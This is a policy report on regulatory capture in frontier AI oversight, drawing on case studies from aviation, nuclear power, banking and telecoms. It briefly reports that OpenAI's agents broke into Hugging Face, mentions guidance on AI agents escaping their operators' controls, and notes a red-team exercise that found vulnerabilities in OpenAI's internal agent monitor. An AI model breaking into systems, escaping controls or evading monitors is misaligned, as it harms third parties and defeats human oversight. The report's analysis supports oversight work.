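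A typical entry in a meeting register gives only the date, the participants and a few words on the subject. A register that covers only senior officials also omits the technical meetings where staff settle the details.

Meeting counts are also easy to misread. Suppose a regulator holds 90 meetings with companies in a year and 10 with campaign groups. If it called 60 of the company meetings to question firms about their safeguards, the relevant comparison for lobbying is 30 to 10. A crowded plenary and a private workshop also each count as one meeting, although the difference between them was central to the dispute over the EU code.

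A high ratio of industry meetings to other meetings shows whose arguments officials hear most often. Under the theory of cultural capture, this matters even if every meeting is proper. Agencies could make the figures more useful by counting supervisory and lobbying meetings separately, recording who asked for each meeting, and publishing the papers companies hand over.

### Government testing before release

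For frontier AI, the closest equivalent to supervision is access to a model before its public release. In August 2024 OpenAI and Anthropic signed agreements giving the US AI Safety Institute access to their major new models before and after release, according to FedScoop's *OpenAI, Anthropic enter AI agreements with US AI Safety Institute*. Anthropic had already let the UK AI Safety Institute test Claude 3.5 Sonnet before its release that June, and the UK institute shared the results with its US counterpart.

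Developers gave both governments this access voluntarily, so a developer could withdraw or delay it, mainly at the risk of harming its reputation. An institute that wants to test the next model has a reason to avoid offending the developer over the current one. The US centre's official role also leans toward partnership. President Trump's AI plan told the centre to collaborate with leading developers to protect private companies from security risks, according to NIST's *CAISI Works with OpenAI and Anthropic to Promote Secure AI Innovation*.

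The US government controls what its AI safety centre publishes, and by November 2026 the centre had stopped publishing its research, according to *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (ABC News, 2026), an Associated Press story. Two former officials told the AP that the White House had recently asked the centre's staff to report to it informally. Some critics feared the centre would soften its findings in deference to the industry, while others thought being closer to the president could bring the centre more money and prominence.

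The centre is short of money. It receives $10 million a year, about one-eighth of the British institute's budget. OpenAI asked policymakers to give the centre more money and support. A company might want a competent government tester because it values the advice, or because it expects that tester to be more lenient than the alternatives.

The White House also planned to move three of the centre's senior officials onto its own staff, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), which cited a report by The Information. The centre still publishes some general guidance, which, unlike a test result, does not embarrass any particular company. In October it helped write ten voluntary practices for handling incidents in which AI agents escape their operators' controls, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*. Members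 of a consortium run by the centre's parent agency commented on the text.

### Outside evaluators inside the companies

In September 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI promised to let outside evaluators work inside their companies. Anthropic was the first to do so, with METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models. Six METR employees have company computers, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, a Reuters story. They cannot access customer data, legally privileged information or the design of the models.

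Reuters had reported days earlier that both companies wanted significant control over what evaluators could publish because they feared leaks of trade secrets. A person familiar with the talks said Anthropic then became more open. The company is now developing three tiers of access.

| Tier | Evaluator | Access | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit | Narrow investigations | Needs Anthropic's approval |
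| 2 | None named | More information | No approval needed, but Anthropic can redact, and the evaluator can challenge redactions publicly |
| 3 | METR | Similar to an employee's | Similar to tier 2 |

Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings on risks, incidents and practices, but it can require narrowly defined redactions. The company also chooses its evaluators and, because the arrangement is voluntary, can stop inviting them. Unlike the EU code, the arrangement gives regulators no role.

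#### Money and independence

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says evaluators should hold no equity in the company they assess and should not depend on it financially or operationally. METR comes close to this standard. METR's *Featured Research* says it accepts no payment for the work, although companies including Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI have given it access and free use of their models. In August 2026 METR announced that it had raised about $71 million in commitments in six months, so it can financially afford to lose a company's goodwill, but it cannot replace the access that company provides.

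A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the developers they assess. The campaigners who complained about the EU's consultants made much the same point. Accenture, the consultancy that Anthropic named as its first embedded evaluator, fits this standard poorly. The two companies already run a joint business group, and Anthropic pays Accenture directly for its work, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*.

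METR, which depends on companies for access, acknowledged in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* that the need for good relations with them affected the project's design and some smaller judgements. It offered participants a "silent exit option", set a relatively high bar for contesting redactions, and in some cases held back an unflattering claim. It also left some supporting details out of the published version without explicitly telling readers. Ayres and Braithwaite warned that repeated contact could have this effect, though here the evaluator itself disclosed it.

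#### Results that went against the companies

METR has nevertheless published conclusions that its hosts had reason to dislike. In May 2026 it reviewed Anthropic's argument that its models posed little risk of dangerously speeding up AI research, and found that the company's report did not adequately support that conclusion (METR, 2026). Anthropic had relied partly on a survey about how people used its models, which METR considered weak evidence about the overall risk because of its sample size, wording and framing.

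METR's response to Anthropic's next report, in August, was milder but still awkward for the company. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risks from the models of mid-July were low, but thought it "plausible" that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Companies set such thresholds themselves, so an outsider who can see the internal evidence provides a check that the public could not.

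In a broader study published the same day, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR found that Anthropic was developing its AI about twice as fast as a year earlier. METR disclosed that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR considered most informative. METR could state its main conclusions freely and say that it had relied on the redacted evidence, but readers cannot check how well that evidence supports those conclusions.

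Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. He argued that publishing what drives the speed-up would damage the company commercially and help others go faster, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). The second reason, a safety argument, is reasonable, but both reasons support the same redactions, so outsiders cannot tell which mattered more. A government evaluator with legal powers could read the evidence without publishing it, and an official could then judge whether secrecy was necessary.

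The headline finding also may not have hurt Anthropic. The company was preparing to sell shares to the public, and some investors would welcome news that its research had doubled in speed. The criticism of Anthropic's risk reports is better evidence of METR's independence. McCandlish added that the study had begun well before the September pledge and was separate from it, so the study shows little about how embedded evaluators will fare.

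OpenAI has faced criticism too. In October, an employee of METR and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety nonprofit, finished three weeks of attacks on the system OpenAI uses to monitor its internal agents. They found several new vulnerabilities.

Between October 2025 and 5 November 2026, METR's *Updates* lists seven reviews of Anthropic's models, reports or systems, three of OpenAI's, and none devoted to any other developer. A developer with no critical reviews may be safer than Anthropic, or it may have allowed fewer people to examine its work.

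## Case studies from aviation, nuclear power, banking and telecoms

Meeting registers and career histories rarely show what officials and companies did when they worked together. Investigators who can read internal emails and question staff may find out, but they usually start after a disaster or scandal. Aviation, banking and telecoms have all had such inquiries or formal decisions, but much of the evidence on nuclear power comes from people in the industry.

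### Aviation: Boeing employees who acted for the regulator

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) lets aircraft manufacturers do much of the work of checking their own designs against its rules, and in 2005 it gave them more authority to do so. At Boeing, employees known as authorised representatives assess systems and designs on the FAA's behalf. This gives the regulator access to engineers it could not easily hire.

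The FAA certified the Boeing 737 MAX in March 2017. Two of the aircraft crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. In both crashes a faulty sensor triggered MCAS, new flight-control software that repeatedly pushed the plane's nose down. Boeing had let the software act on a single sensor, and most pilots did not know it existed.

In *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), Democratic staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure called the FAA's weak oversight "the pernicious result of regulatory capture". They had collected an estimated 600,000 pages of records and held two dozen official interviews.

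Much of the evidence concerns representatives who did not pass on what they knew. In 2012 a Boeing test pilot in a simulator took more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS activated wrongly, and judged the result "catastrophic". Federal guidelines assume that pilots respond within four seconds. Four representatives knew about the test, and the committee found no evidence that any of them told the FAA. In 2013 a representative agreed to a plan to present MCAS as an addition to an existing system. Boeing feared that calling it a "new function" would mean more certification work and pilot training. In 2016 a representative raised concerns inside Boeing, but not with the FAA, about repeated activation and bad sensor data, which later contributed to both crashes. The committee accepted that not all of this conduct broke FAA rules.

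The committee also obtained two staff surveys, one from each side of the relationship.

| Who answered | What they reported | Share of respondents |
|---|---|---|
| Boeing's authorised representatives, 2016 | They perceived "undue pressure" | 39% |
| Boeing's authorised representatives, 2016 | They worried about the consequences of reporting it | 29% |
| FAA aviation safety staff, 2020 | The agency would not address safety concerns | 49% |
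| FAA aviation safety staff, 2020 | Fear of retribution was one reason staff did not report problems | 34% |
| FAA aircraft certification staff, 2020 | Outside influence on the agency was too strong and affected safety | 56% |

Boeing's 2016 survey is better evidence of how the arrangement worked because it predates the crashes. FAA staff answered their survey after a year of public criticism, and some may have blamed industry influence in hindsight.

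Boeing's concealment explains much of the MCAS failure, without any deference by the FAA. FAA officials agreed to remove MCAS from the flight manual hours after Boeing had approved a more powerful version. They did not learn of the redesign until after the first crash, so they could not have been deferring to Boeing about it. In January 2021 Boeing admitted, in a settlement with the US Justice Department, that two of its pilots had deceived the FAA about the software.

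The MCAS failure is weaker evidence of capture than two decisions in which FAA managers had the facts and still sided with Boeing. They overruled their own specialists on lightning protection for the 787, and they accepted Boeing's argument that fitting the MAX with a modern system for alerting the crew to faults would be impractical and expensive.

Government auditors put more weight on poor procedures. According to AVweb's *OIG 737 MAX Audit Finds FAA Process Issues*, they found that the FAA and Boeing had followed established processes, but that the FAA's guidance was inadequate and it did not fully understand Boeing's safety assessments. This does not rule out capture, because industry may have influenced the processes. Congress had encouraged the FAA to delegate more.

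The FAA's sanctions were also small for a company of Boeing's size. In 2015 the FAA settled 13 enforcement investigations with Boeing for $12 million, with up to $24 million more due if Boeing broke the agreement. The initial payment was about 0.015% of Boeing's gross profit over roughly the previous five years, which was more than $80 billion. The Washington Post reported in June 2019 that Boeing had missed some of its obligations, but the FAA had not demanded the extra money.

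Congress changed the law in December 2020 so that the FAA approves the people who represent it inside manufacturers and can penalise managers who interfere with them. Two months later, the DOT Office of Inspector General's *Weaknesses in FAA's Certification and Delegation Processes Hindered Its Oversight* made 14 recommendations. The FAA accepted them all, but the auditors still doubted that its oversight of Boeing could identify future high-risk problems. They wrote that "much work remains", according to Gates (2021) in *Watchdog highlights ‘weaknesses’ in FAA oversight, urges further reform*.

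Staff of the Republican-led Senate Commerce Committee, drawing on whistleblower accounts, reported that Boeing had improperly influenced simulator tests while the FAA was deciding whether the MAX could fly again. If so, the FAA deferred to Boeing even after two disasters and under intense scrutiny. In 2024, an expert panel that Congress had ordered to review Boeing found that company employees who represent the FAA could still suffer retaliation, for example in decisions about their pay.

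### Nuclear power: an industry that inspects itself

American nuclear companies went further toward self-regulation, with better results. In March 1979, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. A panel set up by President Carter recommended an industry safety body (Claims Journal, *Nuclear Safety Model May Prove Useful for Oil Industry*, 2010), and industry leaders founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in less than six months (Wallace, *Creation of Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO)*, 2011). Every American nuclear power company belongs to INPO and pays dues.

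INPO evaluates each plant every two years. According to Reliabilityweb's *Learning from the Transformation of Commercial Nuclear Power*, a team of its own staff and experienced people from other plants spends two weeks watching how the site works. The companies also help each other directly. In one case, an employee of the power company Exelon spent a week advising operators at a plant owned by a competitor, Entergy, with his managers' support.

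Jim Ellis, then INPO's chief executive, summarised the results in pairs of numbers, including 63 and 92, and 7 and 0. The first pair matches the industry's usual figures, before and after INPO, for the percentage of potential output that plants could supply. The second matches those for the typical number of unplanned automatic shutdowns a year. The gains had many causes, including profit, since a plant that rarely shuts down sells more electricity. In frontier AI, by contrast, a safety test may delay a profitable release.

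The accident record also improved, although a single accident is limited evidence. By Wallace's count, American reactors had run for about 400 reactor-years before Three Mile Island. They have run for roughly 4,600 since without another meltdown at a power plant. If the risk per reactor-year had never changed, the chance that the only meltdown would fall in the first 400 of those 5,000 reactor-years is about 8%. The record therefore suggests that plants became safer, but it cannot show how much INPO contributed.

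#### Why it worked

Rees's *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), the first in-depth account of this change, gives one explanation in its title. The public did not distinguish between nuclear companies, so an accident at the worst plant could ruin the best. Wallace links Three Mile Island to the cancellation of 100 planned plants and a 32-year gap in new licences. Slower growth in electricity demand and high construction costs also ended many of those projects, but executives had reason to fear a second accident.

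Insurance is a more disputed explanation. Under the Price-Anderson Act, each nuclear company must help pay for a severe accident at any other company's plant. Devanney, a blogger scornful of the public regulator, argues that this made the companies police each other and that a plant outside INPO would find it nearly impossible to get insurance. But in 1979 a company's share was at most $5 million per reactor, too little to explain why the industry acted so fast. Congress raised the limit to $63 million in 1988, so shared liability probably did more to keep INPO strong than to create it.

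INPO also had the backing of a public regulator, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), whose power to shut plants puts a credible threat at the top of the sanctions pyramid. In 1987 the NRC closed the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania after learning that operators had slept on duty. INPO had criticised the plant for years with little effect. After the shutdown it took its criticism to the owner's board, and the company's top executives left the following year. Ellis wrote that self-regulation is "not perfect and not sufficient". When a presidential commission considered a similar body for offshore oil drilling in 2010, its co-chairman Bill Reilly said the body would have to supplement strong federal regulation.

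Even this combination of industry body and regulator has failed. In 2002 workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found that acid had eaten almost through the lid of the reactor. INPO had not noticed the problem on its visits. The NRC had let the owner postpone an inspection that would have found it, and the NRC's inspector general concluded that the agency did so largely to limit the owner's costs. The Union of Concerned Scientists (2017), a group critical of the nuclear industry, later argued that many NRC employees did not trust their managers, the same problem the NRC had made plant owners fix.

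INPO also keeps its plant evaluations confidential. This may help inspectors get frank answers from staff, as Ayres and Braithwaite would expect, but it prevents the public from checking whether INPO is lenient. INPO is in such close contact with the regulator that it wrote a section of the NRC's national report under an international safety convention.

### Banking: examiners based inside the banks

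The Federal Reserve Bank of New York supervises some of the largest American banks and stations examiners inside them. In 2009, after the financial crisis, it asked David Beim, a finance professor at Columbia University, to review its supervision on the understanding that his results would stay secret. He interviewed dozens of employees and concluded that the New York Fed had become too risk-averse and too deferential to the banks, according to PropertyCasualty360's *Inside the New York Fed* (2014). Examiners were afraid to contradict their bosses, who often pushed them into a consensus that weakened their findings. Beim advised the New York Fed to hire experts willing to speak up and encourage them to do so.

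Carmen Segarra was one of the specialists the Federal Reserve Bank of New York hired after David Beim's review. She joined in late 2011, worked on the team inside Goldman Sachs, and concluded that Goldman had no adequate firm-wide policy on conflicts of interest. She says her superiors pressed her to change this finding and dismissed her in May 2012 when she refused. She had secretly recorded about 46 hours of conversations, and the news organisation ProPublica and the radio programme This American Life reported on the recordings in September 2014.

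The recordings are valuable because the speakers did not expect the public to hear them. In one, officials prepare to question Goldman about a deal with the Spanish bank Santander that their senior supervisor considered legal but dubious. They then raise it mildly, and afterwards one of them worries about putting Goldman on the defensive. Under capture theory this would count as deference, though Ayres and Braithwaite might call it an attempt to keep information flowing. To decide between these readings, we would need to know whether officials used what they learned to make Goldman change anything.

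The New York Fed rejected Segarra's allegations and said it had dismissed her for her performance. A judge threw out her lawsuit in 2014 because the guidance she accused Goldman of breaching was not a law or regulation, so the court never ruled on whether her finding was right. Segarra also chose what to record, and her 46 hours of recordings cover a small part of one team's work.

Beim spoke to many more people for his review, but he relied on what they remembered soon after a crisis for which they had reason to blame their managers. Together, the two sources are stronger evidence of a culture of deference than either is alone, but they do not show that it caused the crisis. Even a fearless examiner would have been limited by the law, which had focused the Federal Reserve's supervision of banking groups on the safety of their bank subsidiaries and made it depend heavily on other agencies.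 No federal regulator had enough authority to deal with risks to the whole system.

At both the FAA and the New York Fed, managers weakened or overruled specialists' findings. The statistical studies of patent examiners and SEC lawyers would miss this form of capture because they compare individual officials rather than the managers who can overrule them.

### Telecoms: an industry code that the regulator stopped accepting

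Australia's telecoms companies have written their own consumer protection code since 2007. It covers advertising, sales, contracts, billing and debt, and the companies revised it in 2012, 2015 and 2019, according to the draft fifth edition, Communications Alliance's *Telecommunications Consumer Protections Code* (2025). Communications Alliance also helped draft the online safety codes. The regulator, the Australian Communications and Media Authority (ACMA), registers the telecoms code under much the same legal test that eSafety applied to the online safety codes.

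In October 2025 ACMA refused the industry's new draft code because it thought the protections were too weak on responsible selling, credit checks, disconnection and information about mobile coverage (ACMA, 2025). It gave the industry 30 days to fix the existing code. In March 2026 it said it still did not have a code it could register and would write a standard itself (ACMA, 2026). Its reasons were that people relied on phones far more than in 2019, that network outages and poor selling practices had damaged confidence, and that a standard would give it stronger powers that it could use sooner.

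ACMA had already moved some subjects from the code into its own standards, including financial hardship, complaint handling, and support for customers facing domestic violence. Consumer groups wanted it to go further, and an alliance of 23 organisations asked the minister to order standards for the remaining protections, according to Consumer Action Law Centre's *Fair Call Coalition*. ACCAN's *2025 TCP Code must be scrapped* claims that even some telecoms companies thought the code was deficient.

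ACMA's refusal of the 2025 draft looks like independence, but ACMA also called the draft a "marked improvement" on the 2019 code, which had passed the same test. Either the community's needs had risen, as ACMA argued, or ACMA had been too lenient in 2019. Public anger may have contributed to the refusal. An Optus outage in September 2025 had left customers unable to call emergency services for 14 hours, and Orange City Life's *Telcos face stiffer penalties for misleading customers* (2026) reported a link to two deaths. But ACMA said it had given the industry extensive feedback throughout the drafting, so the outage was probably not the only cause.

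A separate ACMA standard, which took effect in June 2026, required companies to use the same categories of signal strength in their coverage maps. Telstra, the largest network, had claimed to cover more than 3 million square kilometres. Its figure fell to 2.14 million under the standard, according to Information Age's *New rules force telcos to redraw coverage maps*. The fall does not prove that Telstra had misled customers. Australia's competition regulator declined to pursue the company, partly because there had been no consistent way to measure coverage. The industry could have agreed on one itself, but Telstra had little reason to want it because it claimed the largest network.

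Small providers object to the change. The Internet Association of Australia (2026), which represents them, worried that the regulator's replacement would not take enough account of how they operate. Nottingham complained that industry codes favoured large platforms, so small companies may lose influence whether industry or the regulator writes the rules. TelSoc, a telecoms society, asked how far operators should escape consumer protections merely because they are small.

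The transition has also been slow. The industry began its review in 2023, and the law required ACMA to let it try to improve the code before imposing a standard. In November 2026, Legal 500's *ACMA's Priorities* (2026) still advised companies to prepare for proposed consumer protection reforms. The 2019 code stays in force until the standard starts, so customers have waited more than three years for protections that both sides agreed needed improving. Meanwhile, Parliament raised the maximum fine for breaching an industry code from A$250,000 to more than A$10 million, which reduces the advantage of a standard over a code.

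ACMA still accepts codes drafted by industry, even though Parliament is repealing the online safety codes. In early 2026 it registered two industry codes on emergency calls, according to its *Action on telco consumer protections* (2026). These cover technical matters such as testing phones and networks, where companies have the knowledge and, after the outages, a strong interest in avoiding failure. Stricter rules on selling and debt collection, by contrast, reduce the companies' revenue. For frontier AI, this suggests that industry could safely draft more of the rules on how to run a test than on what result should stop a release.

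### Four conditions compared

| Condition | Aviation | Nuclear power | Banking | Telecoms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent expertise | Present, but managers overruled it | Strong, with inspectors from other plants | Present, but managers weakened its findings | Enough to reject weak drafts |
| Credible sanction | Weak, with small fines | Strong, because the NRC can close plants | Strong powers that officials hesitated to use | Weak until the 2026 changes |
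| Shared exposure to one firm's failure | Low | High | High, but governments rescued banks | Low |
| Outside scrutiny | Mostly after the crashes | Low for INPO, higher for the NRC | Very low | High |

Expertise did not protect the public where managers could override it. All four industries had sanctions on paper, but their effect depended on whether companies expected officials to use them. The nuclear industry regulated itself most effectively despite little outside scrutiny, which suggests that fear of another company's failure can partly replace public pressure. Banks also had reason to fear each other's failures, but they could expect governments to absorb some of the loss.

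Frontier AI partly meets the first condition. Britain's AI Security Institute, the EU's scientific panel and METR all have independent experts, but these experts are few and rely on access that developers often give voluntarily. An AI agency could learn from the FAA and the New York Fed by letting specialists record their disagreements, so that outsiders can later see when managers overruled them.

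The EU gained a credible sanction, on paper, in August 2026 and has so far used it to request information. The White House accord has no sanction. Australia has proposed rules for developers that train large models there, according to Mondaq's *Australia's AI Infrastructure Consultation* (2026). The rules could require them to report incidents to the authorities. Comments on the proposal closed on 9 October, and it is not yet law.

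Among these conditions, AI developers most clearly lack the kind of shared exposure that nuclear companies have. A disaster at one AI company could bring strict rules for all of them, but no law makes one developer pay for another's accident. Two months after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, OpenAI and Anthropic promised to admit outside evaluators. This resembles the response to Three Mile Island, but most developers have not made the same promise. Nuclear companies in 1979 also mostly sold electricity in separate regions, so they lost little by sharing what they knew, whereas an AI developer that helps a rival may lose customers to it. A compulsory insurance pool would make developers care about each other's safety, but insurers would struggle to price a risk with no accident record.

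Outside scrutiny of frontier AI is uneven, because METR has to leave redacted evidence out of its reports and the US testing centre no longer publishes its research. In aviation, scrutiny came mostly after people had died, which would be too late for the most severe AI risks.

### What cases chosen for their outcomes cannot prove

The Boeing and New York Fed cases are famous because something went wrong, and the INPO case because its industry improved. Choosing cases by their outcomes can make a common practice look like a cause. Suppose 80 of 100 regulators work closely with industry, 20 keep their distance, and 5% of each group fail badly. An inquiry into the five failures would find close relationships in four of them, even though closeness made no difference.

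The FAA delegated certification work for decades and, according to the DOT Office of Inspector General, historically maintained an excellent safety record during that time. Delegation may have helped by letting FAA staff concentrate on the most important systems, or it may have gradually done damage that the 737 MAX crashes exposed. The crashes don't show which is true, and inquiries rarely examine the aircraft that flew safely.

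Four cases are also too few to separate the effects of the four conditions. Nuclear power differs from banking in sanctions, inspectors, technology and profits all at once, and the conditions were drawn from the same histories they are supposed to explain. A fairer test would compare companies under one regulator. The FAA delegates work to other manufacturers, but the House committee investigated only Boeing. If those manufacturers' representatives reported less pressure and passed more bad news to the FAA, the fault would lie more with Boeing than with delegation.

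## Interviews, polls and news analyses on industry influence over AI policy

AI policy is too new to have produced inquiries like those into Boeing or the New York Fed. Researchers have instead interviewed people who work on it and analysed news reports, while pollsters have asked the public whom it trusts to write the rules. None of this work measures whether a rule became weaker, which showing capture would require, but some of it covers kinds of influence that can't be seen in the drafts of a code.

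### Interviews with policy experts

*How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* (2024), by Wei, Ezell and colleagues, draws on 17 interviews with experts about industry's influence over American policy for general-purpose AI. The interviews took place in January and February 2024, and one was with a group. The researchers found interviewees through employers, published lists of experts, web searches and referrals, and sought a mix of backgrounds and political outlooks. Two interviews were with congressional staffers, one current and one former, five were with researchers, and ten were with people at think tanks, advocacy groups and a foundation, four of these in Europe. The researchers did not approach anyone then working for a developer of general-purpose models.

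Each interviewee saw a table of ways industry can influence policy, could add to it, and said which ways mattered most at the time.

| Channel | What it involves | Interviews that named it, out of 17 |
|---|---|---|
| Agenda-setting | Steering which problems and solutions officials consider | 15 |
| Advocacy | Lobbying, private meetings, dinners and briefings | 13 |
| Academic capture | Shaping research through money, computing power or jobs | 10 |
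| Information management | Withholding information about models or releasing only the flattering parts | 9 |
| Status | Officials deferring to people with technical or social prestige | 7 |
| Media capture | Influencing coverage through sponsorship or personal ties | 7 |

The revolving door ranked lower, coming up in fewer than seven interviews. Two experts thought it was not yet a major issue. Others expected it to grow once governments had AI rules to enforce, because companies would want to hire the people who wrote them. One compared AI to nuclear energy in the 1950s, when few credible experts were independent of the industry. The interviewees' examples mostly concerned legislators' staff rather than regulators. A senior aide to Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, joined Microsoft. Microsoft was later the only company with two representatives at the first AI forum Schumer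 organised. The hire may have helped, but a company of Microsoft's size might have got two seats anyway.

The low ranking may also be out of date. Five of the eight moves between industry and government listed earlier happened after these interviews, although that list is too incomplete to show a trend.

Agenda-setting ranked first partly because it takes many forms. Companies told policymakers that regulation would help China win an AI race, or that safety and innovation were opposed. They also published their own safety policies, such as Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, and some interviewees worried that these would become the template for legislation. A former congressional staffer said that companies preferred to argue over technical details, where officials were bound to lose, and compared this to disputing the military's statistics with the military.

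Most interviewees did not think that industry had captured American AI policy. They worried mainly that rules would be too weak or never arrive. Only three discussed companies using regulation to hold back competitors, and one of them said the idea did not apply when training a model costs billions of dollars. This is some evidence against the R Street Institute's theory that large developers gain from strict rules, but the interviewees included no developers, who would know most about it.

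The counts show how many experts considered a channel important, not how much it changed policy. A gap of two interviews between agenda-setting and advocacy means little in a sample this small. The experts' jobs may also have affected the ranking. Someone at an advocacy group meets industry lobbyists regularly and is less likely to hear about an official's private talks with a future employer.

Wei and colleagues checked the interviews against public records where they could. In Washington, industry hired 85% of the lobbyists who worked on AI in 2023. In Brussels, 77% of the registered meetings that senior members of the European Commission held on AI that year were with industry. These figures support the experts' view that companies get more access, but they do not separate lobbying from meetings that officials called to ask questions.

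The experts also disagreed about what regulation is for. They mentioned preventing harm in 15 interviews, but the next most common goal came up in only seven. In all, they named 14 goals, including innovation, privacy and legal certainty. Two observers who rank these goals differently could disagree about whether the same weakened rule went against the public interest.

### The remedies they proposed

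Wei and colleagues mainly wanted governments and civil society groups to have their own technical staff, and universities, think tanks and auditors to have funding that did not come from AI companies. One proposal was to fully fund NIST, the agency that houses the American AI testing centre. They also wanted groups outside industry to have a say before officials draft anything, because the way a law is first framed is hard to change.

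The researchers suggested enforcing stricter limits on the jobs officials can take after leaving government. They also suggested training ethics offices to understand AI companies. One interviewee said that conflict-of-interest reviews were less rigorous for AI than for older industries because the reviewers did not know what the jobs involved. But the researchers warned that limits on later jobs have to be balanced against a government's need for people who know the technology. They proposed better pay and working conditions as another way to keep staff.

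Most interviewees doubted that transparency rules would be enough to curb industry's influence, and many thought targeted measures against cultural capture were largely unworkable. These doubts weaken the case for publishing registers of officials' meetings. A register would still give outsiders a starting point, but it can't record cultural influences such as an official's admiration for a famous engineer.

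The former congressional staffer said that having technical experts in congressional offices, some in posts paid for by companies, sometimes made the strictest forms of regulation less likely. The experts may have stopped unworkable ideas, or they may have brought their sponsors' assumptions with them. The studies of officials recruited from industry did not settle this question either.

### News articles coded for signs of capture

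*Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (Birhane, Angius and colleagues, 2026) lists 27 mechanisms of capture in five categories and reports 249 instances of them in 100 news articles.

The researchers tested the list on a first set of 25 articles, drawn at random from 100 that experts had collected. The other 75 were Reuters stories from around four events: Britain's AI summit and the final negotiations on the EU AI Act (October 2023 to February 2024), the South Korean summit (spring 2024) and the Paris summit (early 2025). The researchers started with more than 24,000 search results, kept only Reuters stories because an analysis of news sites had rated Reuters the most reliable, filtered those by title, and sampled from the remaining 181.

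Two members of the team read each article separately, picked mechanisms from the list and copied out the passages that supported their choice. They then discussed every difference and dropped any label they could not agree on. Before the discussions, they had chosen identical mechanisms for 21 articles, partly overlapping ones for 44, and entirely different ones for 35. Discussion can correct oversights, but this much initial disagreement suggests that another pair of readers might have produced a different total.

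| | 25 articles collected by experts | 75 Reuters articles |
|---|---|---|
| Instances of all mechanisms | 79 | 170 |
| Average per article | 3.2 | 2.3 |
| Articles that reported lobbying | 40% | 3% |
| Articles that reported the revolving door | 24% | 5% |

The choice of articles affected the results. Experts who follow regulatory capture collect stories about lobbyists, whereas a news agency covering a summit mostly reports what politicians and executives said there.

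The two main categories were influence over public discussion, such as exaggerating what AI can do or playing down its risks, and "elusion of law", in which companies disregard antitrust, privacy, copyright or labour law, or interpret it in contentious ways. About half the articles also contained an argument that served to justify industry's position. The most common, that regulation stifles innovation, appeared in 16 of the 100 articles, followed by complaints about red tape in 15.

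The revolving door accounted for only 10 of the 249 instances, six of them in the United States, three in Britain and one in France. In four of the ten, officials still held a stake in a company while in public office.

Taking part in rule-making was not among the ten most common mechanisms either. Birhane and colleagues counted it only where the company or other body had no clear legal mandate to take part. Work on Australia's industry codes would not count, and work on the EU code probably would not, because both have a basis in statute. The study therefore provides little evidence for or against co-regulation, although its title might suggest otherwise.

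Birhane and colleagues also define a mechanism much more broadly than Carpenter and Moss define capture. An executive who complains in public that a rule is unfair counts as "playing victim", and lobbying counts whether or not it changes anything. Birhane and colleagues say that they did not try to measure how much capture occurs and cannot link the mechanisms to regulatory outcomes. They found at least one mechanism in 89 of the 100 articles, but they had chosen articles about AI regulation, so this does not show how often companies behave this way.

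The average number of mechanisms per Reuters article rose from about two in the first two periods to about three around the Paris summit. Industry may have become more aggressive, or the summit may have attracted more speeches against regulation. The researchers acknowledged that changes in Reuters' reporting could also affect their findings.

### Polls on who should write the rules

The most relevant polls concern social media rather than AI. According to the campaign group Reset.Tech, only 21% of Australian adults trusted the social media industry to write its own codes, and most would have preferred independent regulators to draft codes on safety and privacy. Among teenagers, 14% trusted social media companies to "write the rules". Reset.Tech's summary gives neither the number of people polled nor the full questions.

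The exact wording would matter a lot. A question about companies writing their own codes describes self-regulation, because it leaves out the regulator. Someone could distrust the industry and still accept a system where companies draft the codes and a sceptical official decides. The preference for regulators as drafters is more informative, because it reflects a choice between two possible drafters.

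A separate survey of more than 1,000 parents of school-aged children had a similar result. Only 28% thought technology companies should be responsible for setting their own industry standards, according to Rintoul's article *Trust in big tech erodes at every level* in the Australian newspaper The Nightly. The three percentages come from different groups and questions, so they do not show that parents are more trusting than other adults.

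More recent polls have covered other questions. For its *AI attitudes report February 2026* (2026), the Australian philanthropic foundation Minderoo surveyed 2,010 adults in January. Of these, 73% considered the role of big technology companies a very or moderately important issue, and 68% said the same of AI. The Australia Institute's September poll covered whether there should be a legal duty, but not who should write its details.

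None of these polls included a question about who should write the rules for developers of the most capable AI models. A useful poll would describe the options neutrally and let people choose between a regulator's draft, an industry draft that a regulator can reject, and a draft by independent experts. It could also have separate questions about technical testing methods and the level of risk that should stop a release, because people may trust companies to decide the first but not the second.

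Public opinion is a poor test of a rule's quality, because few people have read the codes and a strict code could be unpopular because of who wrote it. But legitimacy affects how a regulator can defend its work. Inman Grant cited industry's authorship as a reason for confidence in the Australian codes. If most Australians share the attitudes in these polls, that authorship would make many of them suspect that the codes require too little.

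### Comparison with the drafting records

The interviews match the records of how the codes developed in several respects. The experts thought that companies influence policy mostly through arguments and information, as Google and Microsoft seem to have done over discrimination in the EU code. The former congressional staffer suspected that large companies like rules that codify what they already do, because competitors then have to pay to catch up. By eSafety's own account, the Australian codes are rules of this kind.

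Two European interviewees said that the largest companies may have the most control over what trade associations decide. Another expert said the industry's biggest channel of influence is the appearance of consensus, because governments tend to defer to it. Both remarks are relevant to the Australian codes, which do not show which member asked for which clause. A regulator could reduce this influence by requiring associations to publish their members' dissenting views with each draft.

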